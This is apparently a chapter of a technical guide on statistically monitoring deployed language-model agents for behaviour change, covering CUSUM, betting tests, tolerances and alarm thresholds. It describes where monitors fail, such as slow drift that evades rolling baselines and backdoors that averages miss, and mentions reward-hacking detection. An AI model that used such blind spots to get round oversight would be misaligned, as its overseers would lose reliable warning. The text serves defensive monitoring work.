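A stream can also be the words of a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how many tokens a language model produces between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. A hallucination was a passage that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. The test set had 2,700 generated texts, of which 943 contained at least one hallucination. Each detector received 33 measurements per token, such as the probability the model had given that token, and could use only the text so far. Itkin set every detector's threshold to give an average of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

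Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for 33 measurements at once, so Itkin trained a neural network to estimate it. The network processes the tokens in order and retains some information about earlier ones. Feeding its output into a CUSUM gave an average delay of 11.5 tokens among detected hallucinations, while comparing the output directly with a threshold gave 13.4. A simple linear model that scored each token separately had an average delay of 30.8 tokens.

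About two-thirds of this gain came from a better score. A more flexible model that still judged each token separately reduced the delay to 17.9 tokens. Accumulating the evidence in a CUSUM saved a further 4.5 tokens. The last 1.9 tokens, from the network's use of context, could be noise.

These delays also exclude the hallucinations that a detector missed. The learned CUSUM caught only 24% of them and the linear model 31%, so the CUSUM's speed may partly reflect which cases it caught. The flexible model without memory caught 40%, so it might be the better choice if an alarm six tokens later is acceptable. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens for these measurements, far below the detectors' delays. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score, which captures less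 than a quarter of the information the measurements seem to contain.

### Single steps compared with whole segments

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared separate tests with a change-point method. They wanted to know which steps in a language model's written reasoning alter its answer. At each step, they had the model continue 50 times and recorded how often it reached its original answer. An important step should appear as a jump in the resulting series of percentages.

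One method finds the jumps by testing each percentage against the one before it. The alternative divides the whole series into flat segments, with a penalty for each additional segment, and compares the averages on either side of a boundary. It labels a step only if the jump can be located at exactly that step and exceeds 10 percentage points with at least 95% certainty.

The researchers tried both methods on simulated series. On flat series, where any label is an error, the change-point method mislabelled fewer than 4 in 10,000. It found 73% to 77% of jumps of 20 percentage points. The step-by-step test, at the usual 5% level, found only about 40% of those jumps and mislabelled 14% to 25% of the flat series. When loosened to find as many jumps as the change-point method, the test mislabelled 46% to 53% of the flat series. With a standard correction for multiple tests, it mislabelled 0.2%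 or less of the flat series but found fewer than 5% of the jumps.

Real reasoning has no known correct labels, so the team split the 50 continuations at each step in half, used one half to select steps and checked the selections on the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps the change-point method selected held up on the second half, compared with 10% to 36% for the step-by-step test.

The simulated series suited the change-point method because their levels were flat apart from sudden jumps. In a further simulation where the percentage rose gradually over five steps, the method still attributed the rise to a single step in 81% of series. The method also runs on completed series, so it can use observations from both sides of a jump, whereas a live monitor has to flag a change before most of the later observations arrive. The shop could use a CUSUM to raise the alarm, then apply a method of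 this kind to the stored scores to date the change more precisely.

### Correlated replies and uncertain baselines

The calculations so far assume that the replies are independent and that the shop knows the baseline rate, but neither assumption is quite true. Xie points out that users adapt to a model's earlier answers and that feedback from tools can link one interaction to the next.

Suppose customers who receive a bad promise usually ask twice more to make sure, and the agent repeats the promise each time. The overall rate of bad promises is still 2%, but they now come in threes. Each group adds 3.3 to the total, so two groups within about 40 replies of each other would pass a threshold of 4.9. False alarms would come more than once a day instead of once in ten days. Counting customers instead of replies would solve this particular problem.

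If the shop can't group the observations, it can model how each one depends on earlier ones and monitor the model's prediction errors, a convention described in *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009). *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) suggests either estimating the extra variance that correlation causes or raising the threshold.

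Theory predicts the size of the correction poorly. In the hallucination study, neighbouring values of the learned score had a correlation of 0.94. A formula that ignored this correlation predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens, and the usual formula for correlated data predicted about 126, but the actual delay was 11.5. The shop should therefore set its threshold by replaying long stretches of real, unchanged traffic through the monitor in their original order and counting the false alarms.

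Errors in the baseline are just as damaging. If the shop estimated its 2% from one day of 1,000 replies, the true rate could easily be 2.5%. A CUSUM tuned to give one false alarm every 10,000 replies on average would then give one about every 3,000. Gandy and Kvaløy found that baseline errors substantially affected a CUSUM's run length even with 1,000 past observations.

An average run length taken over many possible baselines can hide the ones that produce a series of early false alarms, because others produce very long run lengths that pull the average up. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases. The shop has only one baseline, which may produce early false alarms even if the average is good.

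Gandy and Kvaløy propose drawing many new samples from the baseline data, with replacement, to see how much the required threshold varies. The shop can then choose a threshold high enough to give a 90% chance that its monitor reaches the intended run length. In their simulations, the higher threshold delayed detection only modestly.

A baseline also has to come from a period when the system was working properly. Şenol followed three models through 100-turn conversations in which they had to track budgets or stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. A monitor that used the first 30 turns as its baseline would have treated most of this drop as normal.

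Şenol then removed the collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the situation at each turn, and tested whether a CUSUM could detect harder questions. Thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini caused no false alarms in that model's 12 unchanged conversations, but caused three in 12 with Llama-3 70B. A change of model can therefore make an old threshold wrong even if the new model is no worse.

Single conversations were also too short. In simulations, the smallest drop a monitor could reliably detect within 33 turns was about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowered that minimum to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. The shop is better off pooling replies from many customers into one stream than running a separate alarm for each customer.

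### Fixed and rolling baselines

A *fixed baseline* comes from one accepted period and stays the same. A *rolling baseline* uses the most recent observations, such as the last 14 days, so it changes with the system. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two in a simulation of AI agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning to stay accurate. Limits based on a fixed early period repeatedly triggered alarms about this normal learning, while limits based on the latest 200 rounds mostly did not.

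The rolling baseline can permanently miss a sudden, lasting change, because observations made after the change gradually replace the older ones in the window. Once they fill the window, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate, as Helm and colleagues prove for independent observations. If the shop uses a 14-day window and misses a change in the first two weeks, it will probably never detect it. A CUSUM that measures scores against a rolling baseline has the same problem, because it gathers evidence of the change only while the change is entering the window.

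Slow drift may never raise an alarm. Suppose the agent's rate of bad promises rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. After 40 weeks it has risen from 2% to 6%, but each day it is only about 0.1 points above the average of the previous 14 days, or one extra bad promise per 1,000 replies. Comparison with a fixed baseline would show the full four-point rise. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate change and also catch anyone who introduces a harmful change slowly enough.

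The shop can run both comparisons. The rolling one detects sudden changes, and the fixed one shows how far the agent has moved from the behaviour that someone last approved. The fixed comparison will raise some alarms about harmless drift, and a person has to review each one. These reviews are worth doing because otherwise the shop's definition of acceptable behaviour changes without anyone deciding that it should.

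### When to reset after an alarm

After an alarm, the shop has to use the reviewer's findings to decide what to do with the running total and the baseline.

If the alarm was false, the shop should reset the total to zero and keep the baseline. It shouldn't remove the unlucky stretch from the baseline data, because removing those high counts would make another false alarm more likely.

If the agent has changed and the shop accepts the change, the old baseline no longer applies. For example, the refund policy may have become more generous, so replies that used to break it are now correct. Ross and colleagues restart their method immediately after the estimated change point and discard everything earlier. Xie notes that calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt after such a break. Until the shop has collected a few thousand replies under the new policy, its stream alarm has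 no reliable false-alarm rate, so people should check more replies by hand.

If the change is real and unacceptable, the shop should keep the old baseline until it has repaired the agent. A program that resets its baseline after every alarm would adopt 6% as the new one and raise no further alarms while the agent continued to make 60 bad promises a day.

In that case the shop also wants to know when the repair has worked, and an ordinary CUSUM is slow to show it. If the agent spent ten days at 6% and the total was left to climb, the total would reach about 267 and take another two weeks after the repair to fall below the threshold. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) proposes letting the total keep running after an alarm, but only up to a limit. In the paper's example, the trouble lasted from observation 20 to 60. The alarm stayed on from 33 to 86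 without a limit, but stopped at 66 when the limit was twice the alarm threshold.

### Confirming a boundary with a second measure

A reliable statistical boundary shows that a score has shifted, but the score may have responded to something other than a change in the meaning of the outputs. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, encountered this problem on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. For two months in the spring of 2026, a program sampled posts roughly every six hours. One score was the average similarity between the embeddings of the posts in a sample, which rises when the agents write about more similar things.

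Kopteva used the same family of change-point methods as Du and colleagues, with a penalty for each additional boundary. She found 12 change points in the similarity score at the penalty selected by a standard criterion, 22 at a lower penalty, and 5 at a higher one. The score also appeared to swing back and forth over several days after she removed a straight-line trend, but not when she subtracted each month's average instead.

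The five boundaries that remained at the highest penalty are the strongest candidates. A second score, which measured how far the average embedding moved between samples, had three boundaries at its own highest penalty, each within two days of one of the five. This gives the candidates some support, but both scores come from the same embeddings, so a burst of repetitive advertising could move both at once.

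Kopteva therefore treats every boundary as a candidate until another measure of meaning also shifts, such as the agents' vocabulary or the difference between newer and older posts. The shift also has to last for several observations on each side of the boundary. If the scores soon return to their old level, she would call the shift a temporary disturbance.

The second measure has to be one that a real change would affect. In Şenol's long conversations, the similarity between GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while its accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, because the model kept repeating the same wrong version of the facts. Anyone who used that similarity to check an accuracy alarm would have dismissed a real failure.

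For the refund agent, good second measures are the share of replies in each cluster of meaning and the refund commands the agent sends in the sandbox. Suppose a new greeting appears and the monitor starts flagging 8 more replies in every 100. If the cluster shares and the commands stay the same, the monitor has probably reacted to the greeting. If the agent has also started refunding 45-day-old kettles, the change is semantic.

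## Making the test ignore changes too small or irrelevant to matter

A second measure can confirm that the meaning of the replies has shifted, but the shift may still be too small to act on. Suppose a new version of the shop's agent makes out-of-policy promises in 2.1% of replies instead of 2%. Nobody would reverse an update over the one extra bad promise a day. Even if the shop knew the old rate exactly, a single test at the 5% level would need about 123,000 replies for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The shop would need four months to collect that many, while a company that sends 100,000 replies a day would have them on the second day. The busiest systems therefore get the most alarms about differences that don't matter.

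With a stricter significance level, this still happens, but it takes more data. The shop needs to test a different question, such as whether harm has risen by more than an agreed amount, whether a behaviour score has moved by more than an agreed distance, or whether the change concerns a topic the shop cares about.

### A tolerance on harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift *harmful* if it makes a system perform substantially worse and *benign* if it does not. They measure performance by *risk*, the average of a loss that must have a fixed upper limit. For the shop, the loss is 1 for an out-of-policy promise and 0 for any other reply, so the risk is simply the share of bad promises. If R₀ is the baseline risk, R the current risk and ε the tolerance, the hypotheses are:

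- Null hypothesis: R ≤ R₀ + ε
- Alternative: R > R₀ + ε

With a tolerance of one percentage point, any rate up to 3% is benign, including any improvement. A new greeting is also benign, however many replies it changes, because it doesn't affect the loss.

The shop knows neither R₀ nor R, so the rule compares two confidence bounds:

1. People label a sample of old replies, and the monitor computes an upper bound U on the baseline risk.
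2. After each new labelled reply, the monitor computes a lower bound L on the current risk. This bound has to hold at every moment at once, because the monitor checks it after every reply.
3. The monitor raises an alarm when L > U + ε.

If the risk stays within the tolerance and each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime is at most 5%.

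Suppose people labelled 10,000 old replies and found 200 bad promises. An exact binomial calculation gives U = 2.3%, so L has to exceed 3.3%. One standard method of computing L would give roughly the following results.

| True rate under the new version | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | Within the tolerance; at most a 5% chance that an alarm ever sounds |
| 3.2% | Beyond the tolerance, but probably no alarm |
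| 4% | Alarm after about 12,700 replies, or 13 days |
| 6% | Alarm after about 820 replies, or less than a day |

The monitor will probably miss a rate of 3.2% because uncertainty about the baseline widens the tolerance. Labelling more old replies would narrow the gap. The choice of bound also matters. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that account for how much the losses vary were much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality, which does not. Hoeffding's inequality would give the shop U = 3.4%, so L would have to pass 4.4%, and the monitor would probably not report even a lasting rise to 4%.

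Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10%. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently do enough harm to trigger an alarm. Moving them off-centre did, although a person would arguably find this the mildest distortion. They also added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A monitor that scored how different the pictures looked would have ranked the harm from these changes badly.

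When the risk can vary over time, the rule tests the average since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a late change. If the agent works normally for 60 days and its risk then jumps to 6%, the average takes another 29 days to pass 3.3%. The shop can avoid most of this delay by starting a new test whenever the supplier announces an update. For unannounced updates, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting another test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any test rejects the null hypothesis. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 observations, so each test needs a far stricter level.

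### Fewer labels from people

The rule needs people to label new replies for as long as the monitor runs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model label most of the data and use a few human labels to correct it. Their estimate of the risk is

η × (model's rate on unlabelled data) + (people's rate on labelled data − η × model's rate on the same labelled data)

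where η controls how much the estimate relies on the model. Suppose a model judge flags 6.7% of 900 replies that nobody has checked. People check another 100 and find 2 bad promises where the judge flags 7. With η = 1, the estimate is 6.7% + 2% − 7%, or 1.7%. The judge can be biased without biasing the estimate, because the same bias appears in both of its terms and cancels out on average. The alarm rule and its guarantee stay the same.

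How much this helps depends on the judge. The shop's item monitor makes mistakes on about 5% of replies, when only 2% are bad. Using it with η = 1 would almost triple the variance of the estimate compared with using the 100 human labels alone. The best value of η, about 0.24, would reduce the variance by 20%. The shop would need to estimate this value from recent data as it goes, as Zhang and colleagues do.

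In the language-model experiment, a small model answered questions that became harder from step 200. At each step the monitor received one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. The true average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. A monitor using only the human labels raised the alarm at about step 530, and adding synthetic labels moved the alarm to about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and an adaptive η, the alarm came at about step 450. These improvements are useful but moderate. Most of the experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a team that wanted 5% would wait longer with either method.

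Some monitors use no human labels after deployment. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to estimate the deployed model's errors. It tracks the share of cases with a high estimated error instead of the average estimate, because a rough estimator can often tell large errors from small ones even when its estimates are inaccurate. On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, tracking this share detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of alarms were false, compared with 67% and 41% when tracking the average.

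The guarantee against false alarms requires that cases with a high estimated error but a low true error do not become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments. The assumption is risky for the shop because a new greeting that makes the judge overestimate error would violate it. A few human labels each day would expose the problem.

### Testing by betting

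A method called testing by betting can produce bounds that hold at every moment, like L, and also underlies the other two approaches. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes it as a game against the null hypothesis. A bettor starts with £1 and, before each observation, puts all their money into a bet on what it will be, never borrowing. A bet is *fair* if £1 spent on it returns no more than £1 on average when the null hypothesis is true. If the bettor becomes rich, the null hypothesis is probably false.

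Suppose the null hypothesis is that at most 3% of the agent's replies contain bad promises, which is the 2% baseline plus the tolerance, and treat the baseline as known. For each £1, one possible bet pays £2 if the next reply contains a bad promise and about 97p if it does not. At a rate of 3%, the average return is

0.03 × £2 + 0.97 × £0.969 = £1.00

so the bet is fair. At 2% the average return is 99p, and at 6% it is £1.03. Each bad promise doubles the bettor's wealth, and 22 harmless replies halve it.

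The alarm sounds when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, that is £20. If the null hypothesis is true, every bet is fair, so a bettor who starts with £1 and stops on reaching £20 can't leave with more than £1 on average. The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

At a rate of 6%, this bettor reaches £20 after about 270 replies on average. At 2.1%, a trivial change, the wealth tends to shrink, and the chance that it ever reaches £20 and raises an alarm is less than 0.4%, however many replies arrive.

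The bettor may stop, continue or change the bet at any time, as long as each bet is placed before the reply it concerns. Ordinary tests don't allow this, but an automated monitor checks its results after every reply and then either stops or continues. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to the same practice, deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

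The choice of bet determines which changes the monitor can find. The bet above suits a rate of 6% and tends to lose money at any rate below about 4.3%, so it would be poor at detecting a rise to 4%. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, the bettor can instead divide the £1 among bets for many possible rates. The table of waiting times above assumes a bettor who divides the £1 evenly among all these bets. L is then the lowest rate against which the bettor has not yet turned £1 into £40, the threshold for a 2.5% chance of error.

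A bettor's failure to make money is not evidence that nothing has changed. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a bet that always returns exactly the stake. This bet is fair, but it makes no money even if every reply is a bad promise.

The logarithm of the wealth in this example is the running total from Page's CUSUM without the floor at zero, for rates of 3% and 6%, so Lorden's formula can estimate how much the tolerance delays detection. At a rate of 6%, each reply provides 0.0121 units of information against a rate of 3%, compared with 0.0267 against 2%. For an average run length of 10,000 replies, ignoring small changes therefore roughly doubles the time the shop takes to detect the large one, from 344 replies to 764.

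A bettor who starts long before a change may also have lost nearly everything by the time it comes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by giving the bettor another £1 at every observation. The total wealth follows the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion, with the return on £1 from the latest bet in place of the likelihood ratio, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1/α. After n observations the bettor has received £n, and fair bets can't be expected to produce more. If the alarm threshold is £10,000, the average run length is therefore at least 10,000 observations. Unlike the original Shiryaev-Roberts method, this one works even when the probabilities before and after a change can't be specified, provided that someone can construct a fair bet.

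Shin and colleagues tested for when the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team improved, and designed the test to ignore small changes in the team's average winning margin. The average had to rise from −1 point or less to above +1 to count as an improvement. They set the test to run for an average of at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

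### A tolerance on a behaviour score

A shop may also want to know about changes that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, such as a shift in how firmly the agent refuses refunds. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) compare the whole distribution of a behaviour score between two models in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They call this task *behavioural shift auditing*.

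Their test sends the same prompt to the baseline model and the current one. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity, giving b for the baseline and b′ for the current model. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, tries to give different values to the two models. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The training algorithm keeps every value of φ between −q and q, for some q below one half, so the wealth never becomes negative. The distance between the two models is the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is at most exp(ε), dividing by exp(ε) makes the bet fair for every pair of models within the tolerance. With ε = 0 the division has no effect, and under mild assumptions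 the test will eventually detect any change in the scores.

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change. They gradually removed the safety training from three open models, including Llama 3 8B, producing ten versions of each. For Llama, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. Comparing a model with itself gave false alarms less than 5% of the time.

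They then added a tolerance to the test. They trained five versions of Llama, each on a different set of ordinary tasks, which made its answers more toxic on average. At a tolerance of 0.0038, the test detected all five versions every time. It detected each version less often as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance from the original. The version with the most toxic answers had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. Its answers were more toxic than those of a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less, so the purpose of an update can be a poor guide to its effect.

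The translation experiment compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. Translation quality on a standard score rose from 0.17 to 0.30, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule would have classified this change as benign because it was an improvement. A developer may still want to know about improvements, but a reviewer should know whether a test detects any change or only harmful ones.

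A value such as 0.0038 means little by itself. Richter and colleagues therefore chose tolerances by measuring differences that someone already accepts:

- For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama and the same model with different sampling settings, which gave 0.0038.
- For translation, they used the distance between Llama with a simple prompt and Llama with a few worked examples in the prompt, which gave about 0.0072.
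- As an upper reference for toxicity, they used the distance to the model trained to refuse less, which gave 0.076.

The shop could set its tolerance by measuring the distance between two wordings of the agent's instructions that it considers equivalent. That distance is an estimate, so the tolerance is approximate even if it is reported to several decimal places.

For a yes-or-no score, the distance is close to the difference between the two rates, so a tolerance of one percentage point is about ε = 0.01. Dividing by exp(0.01) removes about 1% of the bettor's wealth on every request, which is a large loss when bad promises are rare. Suppose the two versions make their mistakes on unrelated requests. Detecting a rise from 2% to 6% at α = 5% would then take about 3,600 requests, even with the best possible φ. If the rate rose only to 4%, which is still double the tolerated rise, the wealth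 would tend to shrink and the alarm would probably never sound. The bet against a known 3% rate is much faster for this purpose. Richter and colleagues' test is better suited to scores that vary on most replies, such as tone.

It also requires answers from the baseline model, so if the supplier is about to withdraw the old version, the shop should first collect that version's answers to a large set of requests.

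### Restricting the changes that count

Both kinds of tolerance work only if the shop has chosen the right score. A shop that scores refund promises will not notice if its agent starts asking customers for their card numbers. A general score, such as distance between embeddings, could pick up that change but would also pick up changes in greetings. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) address this by letting the bettor change the score as evidence accumulates.

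Before each new observation, the bettor looks for the most likely change point in the past data and trains a simple classifier to separate what came before it from what came after. The classifier becomes the next score f. For the bet to be fair, the monitor needs the average of f on unchanged data, which it estimates from a *calibration set* of accepted examples. The return on £1 is

1 + λ × (f(new observation) − average of f over the calibration set)

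where λ, fixed at 0.5, limits how much the bettor can lose. The total wealth follows the e-detector rule, with a fresh £1 at each observation. The classifier must never learn from the calibration set, or the comparison would no longer be fair.

The average is an estimate, so the guaranteed run length holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. But in simulations, false alarms were no more frequent than intended in nearly every case, even with a calibration set of 30, the size Zhou and colleagues used in all their experiments.

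Thirty calibration replies are too few for the shop's rare promises. If 2% of replies contain a bad promise, a set of 30 contains none 55% of the time, and the estimated average is then zero. With that estimate, if f were 1 for a bad promise and 0 otherwise, the bettor would gain on every bad promise and never lose on a harmless reply. A monitor meant to run for 10,000 replies between false alarms would raise one after about 550. The simulations used scores that varied on every observation, and the changes planted in the experiments involved features already present in at least 17% of the data. For a 2% event, the shop should use several thousand calibration replies.

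One version of the bettor works with embeddings. Another looks for changes that it can put into words, in four steps:

1. A language model lists key phrases for each observation. Its prompt describes which kinds of change matter to the monitoring team.
2. A program groups the phrases into topics and estimates when the topics changed and which changed most.
3. The language model turns those topics into yes-or-no questions, which Zhou and colleagues call *concepts*.
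4. The language model answers each question for every observation, and a statistical method keeps the few questions that best show a change.

The prompt in the first step defines which changes the monitor treats as irrelevant. The shop could ask for phrases about amounts, deadlines, conditions and requests for personal data, and leave out greetings and tone. Leaving those out would also hide any semantic change in them, such as a rude refusal, so the list needs as much thought as a judge's question.

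Even when the topics are restricted, the bettor can make money from a trivial change in a relevant topic, given enough data. The shop could add a tolerance by subtracting 0.01 inside the brackets of the return, so that a rise of one point or less in any score gives no expected profit.

#### Restaurant reviews and birds

Zhou and colleagues first planted known changes in two collections. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The bettor that used concepts found the change fastest, and its bets quickly concentrated on questions about atmosphere. It was only slightly slower than a monitor given the exact direction of the change in the embeddings. A fixed monitor whose designers had described the atmosphere change in advance was much slower, apparently because their description did not match the way the embeddings represented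 it.

In some streams of bird photographs, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%. In others, the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The concept and embedding bettors combined detected the changes fastest, followed by concepts alone. For the white crowns, the language model sometimes generated a question about the opposite feature, a dark head, which detects the same change equally well.

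#### The hospital scribe

The third experiment used a real update. At the University of California, San Francisco, an AI scribe drafts notes of patients' visits, and clinicians edit the drafts before signing them. On 25 February 2026, the supplier updated the model behind the rheumatology department's scribe without detailing the changes. Zhou and colleagues used 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. Each observation was the set of edits between the AI's draft and the signed note.

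All the bettors that adapted their scores were substantially faster than the fixed monitors. The bettors that used embeddings, either alone or with concepts, were fastest, and the one that used only concepts took longer. The update had restructured and shortened the whole note, and embeddings are sensitive to broad changes of that kind.

But an embedding alarm would have shown the staff only that something was different. The concepts also showed them what to look for, as in these examples from several runs.

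| Question about each note, in short | Yes before the update | Yes after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Does the draft contain unneeded non-clinical material? | 93% | 60% |
| Did the clinician remove redundant sections? | 86% | 54% |
| Are medication or treatment details missing or wrong in the draft? | 59% | 43% |
| Did the clinician correct or improve diagnostic information? | 38% | 59% |

The hospital's AI operations team found these results more useful for deciding what to do next. The results also matched rheumatologists' reports that the notes were better structured, with less unnecessary information and more precise medication details. The last row is less reassuring because the new drafts may contain more diagnostic errors, although clinicians may instead have had more time for diagnoses because they were deleting less text. Someone has to read the notes to find out which, since the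 percentages fit both explanations. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that a concept may only be correlated with the root cause.

The evidence comes from one update in one department, and the repeated runs drew on the same 490 notes. The method is affordable, with median language-model charges of $13.59 per run on the scribe data and $2.26 on the reviews. Like any method that uses a language model as a judge, it can raise a false alarm when the supplier updates that model.

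Combining embeddings with concepts makes sense for the refund agent. The embeddings could flag a broad change, and the concepts could then show the reviewer whether it concerned greetings or promises.

### Rare disasters and small groups

All these stream monitors rely on averages or shares, which barely respond to a very rare event. Suppose a fault in the new version of the agent makes it refund a customer's entire order history in one reply out of 10,000. The share of bad replies would rise by 0.01 percentage points, a hundredth of the tolerance. The shop would make one such refund every ten days without triggering a stream alarm. A test set of 1,000 requests would miss the fault 90% of the time.

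Giving the disaster a larger loss is only a limited help. If a ruinous refund counts as 1 and an ordinary bad promise as 0.001, one ruinous refund in 10,000 replies raises the average loss sixfold. But the monitor has no evidence of the fault until the first such refund has been paid, and several would have to be paid before there was strong evidence that the rate had risen. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

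For this fault, the shop needs an item alarm that checks each refund before payment, such as a fixed rule that holds any refund larger than its order.

An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of customers pay with gift cards, and an update raises the rate of wrong answers to them from 2% to 80%. The overall rate rises by only 0.78 percentage points, which is within the tolerance. Monitoring gift-card customers separately would show the change clearly, although collecting the evidence would take longer at ten replies a day. Monitoring every possible group this way would multiply false alarms, so the shop should choose the groups for which a failure would be most serious.

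### Who sets the tolerance

For the shop, a tolerance of one percentage point means accepting up to ten extra bad promises a day. If each costs £40, that is £400 a day, or about £146,000 a year. Whoever is responsible for that loss should set the tolerance. The engineer who receives the alarms has a reason to prefer a wide one, and so does a supplier whose contract depends on passing the test.

Different overseers may reasonably choose different tolerances for the same model. Richter and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to hear only about drastic side effects while improving a model could use a generous tolerance. They suggest that a regulator who wants to confirm that a model still behaves like the version it certified might need a strict tolerance or allow no change at all. An outside auditor who relies on the developer's test should therefore ask for the tolerance as well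 as the result.

The shop should set the tolerance before it sees the new version's scores. Otherwise, someone who wants the update can choose a tolerance just wide enough for it to pass, and the stated false-alarm rate no longer applies.

Even a well-chosen tolerance can fail if the baseline moves. Suppose each of five updates raises the rate of bad promises by 0.9 points, and the shop adopts each new version as its baseline. No update exceeds the tolerance of one point, but the rate climbs from 2% to 6.5%. Similarly, five changes of at most ε in Richter and colleagues' distance can add up to 5ε. A rolling baseline misses slow drift in much the same way, except that here someone approves every update.

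As a simple alternative to a relative tolerance, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a fixed limit on the risk itself, such as an alarm whenever accuracy falls below 80%. The shop could cap bad promises at 3%, whichever version is the baseline. The alarm would then sound when L passes 3% instead of 3.3%, because a fixed limit doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate of the old rate. The shop could still accept a first update that raises the rate to 2.9%, but the next one could add only 0.1 percentage points before someone had to decide whether to raise the limit.

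## Setting the alarm threshold from costs, base rates and reviewer time

A 3% cap limits how many bad promises the agent may make overall, but the shop still has to decide which replies a person should read before it pays out. The item monitor's threshold determines which replies those are, and moving it trades false alarms against misses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports this trade-off for most of the language models it tests as monitors of misbehaviour. The shop can set the threshold by putting a price on each kind of error.

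### The cost rule

Suppose the monitor estimates that a reply has probability p of being a real case. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm costs (1 − p)F on average, because the reviewer's time goes to waste only if the reply is harmless. Staying silent costs pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

At the shop, checking a reply takes five minutes and costs £2 in wages. An unnoticed bad promise costs £40. Catching it would have cost £2, so a miss is £38 worse than an alarm, and the limit is 2/(2 + 38), or 5%. The monitor should therefore alert the reviewer to any reply with at least a 1 in 20 chance of being bad. Most alarms will concern replies more suspicious than that, so precision will be well above 5%.

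The shop can also compare two settings without knowing any probabilities. On the ordinary day described at the start, the looser threshold raised 67 alarms and missed 2 bad promises, costing £134 in wages and £80 in losses, £214 in total. The stricter threshold would raise about 22 alarms and miss 8 bad promises, costing £44 in wages and £320 in losses, £364 in total. It would be cheaper only if a miss cost less than about 6.5 times as much as a false alarm.

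The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad promise that raises an alarm and acts in time. If the reviewer stops only half of them, each real alarm saves £20 on average and the limit rises to 10%. The rule also assumes that all bad promises cost the same, but for a £400 promise the limit would be 0.5%. Finally, the rule doesn't account for how many alarms reviewers have already seen that day, although they may stop responding if too many are false.

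The rule also needs a real probability, and a monitor's score often isn't one. In *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), six language models rated 5,021 responses from 0 to 100 for the probability of *reward hacking*, which means passing a test without doing the task it is supposed to measure. With the threshold at 50, the false-alarm rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, largely because GPT-5 Nano gave harmless responses higher scores. To turn scores into probabilities, the shop should group old replies by score and have people count the bad ones in each group. If 8 of 100 replies with scores near 30 turn out to be bad, then a score of 30 means an 8% probability that the reply is bad.

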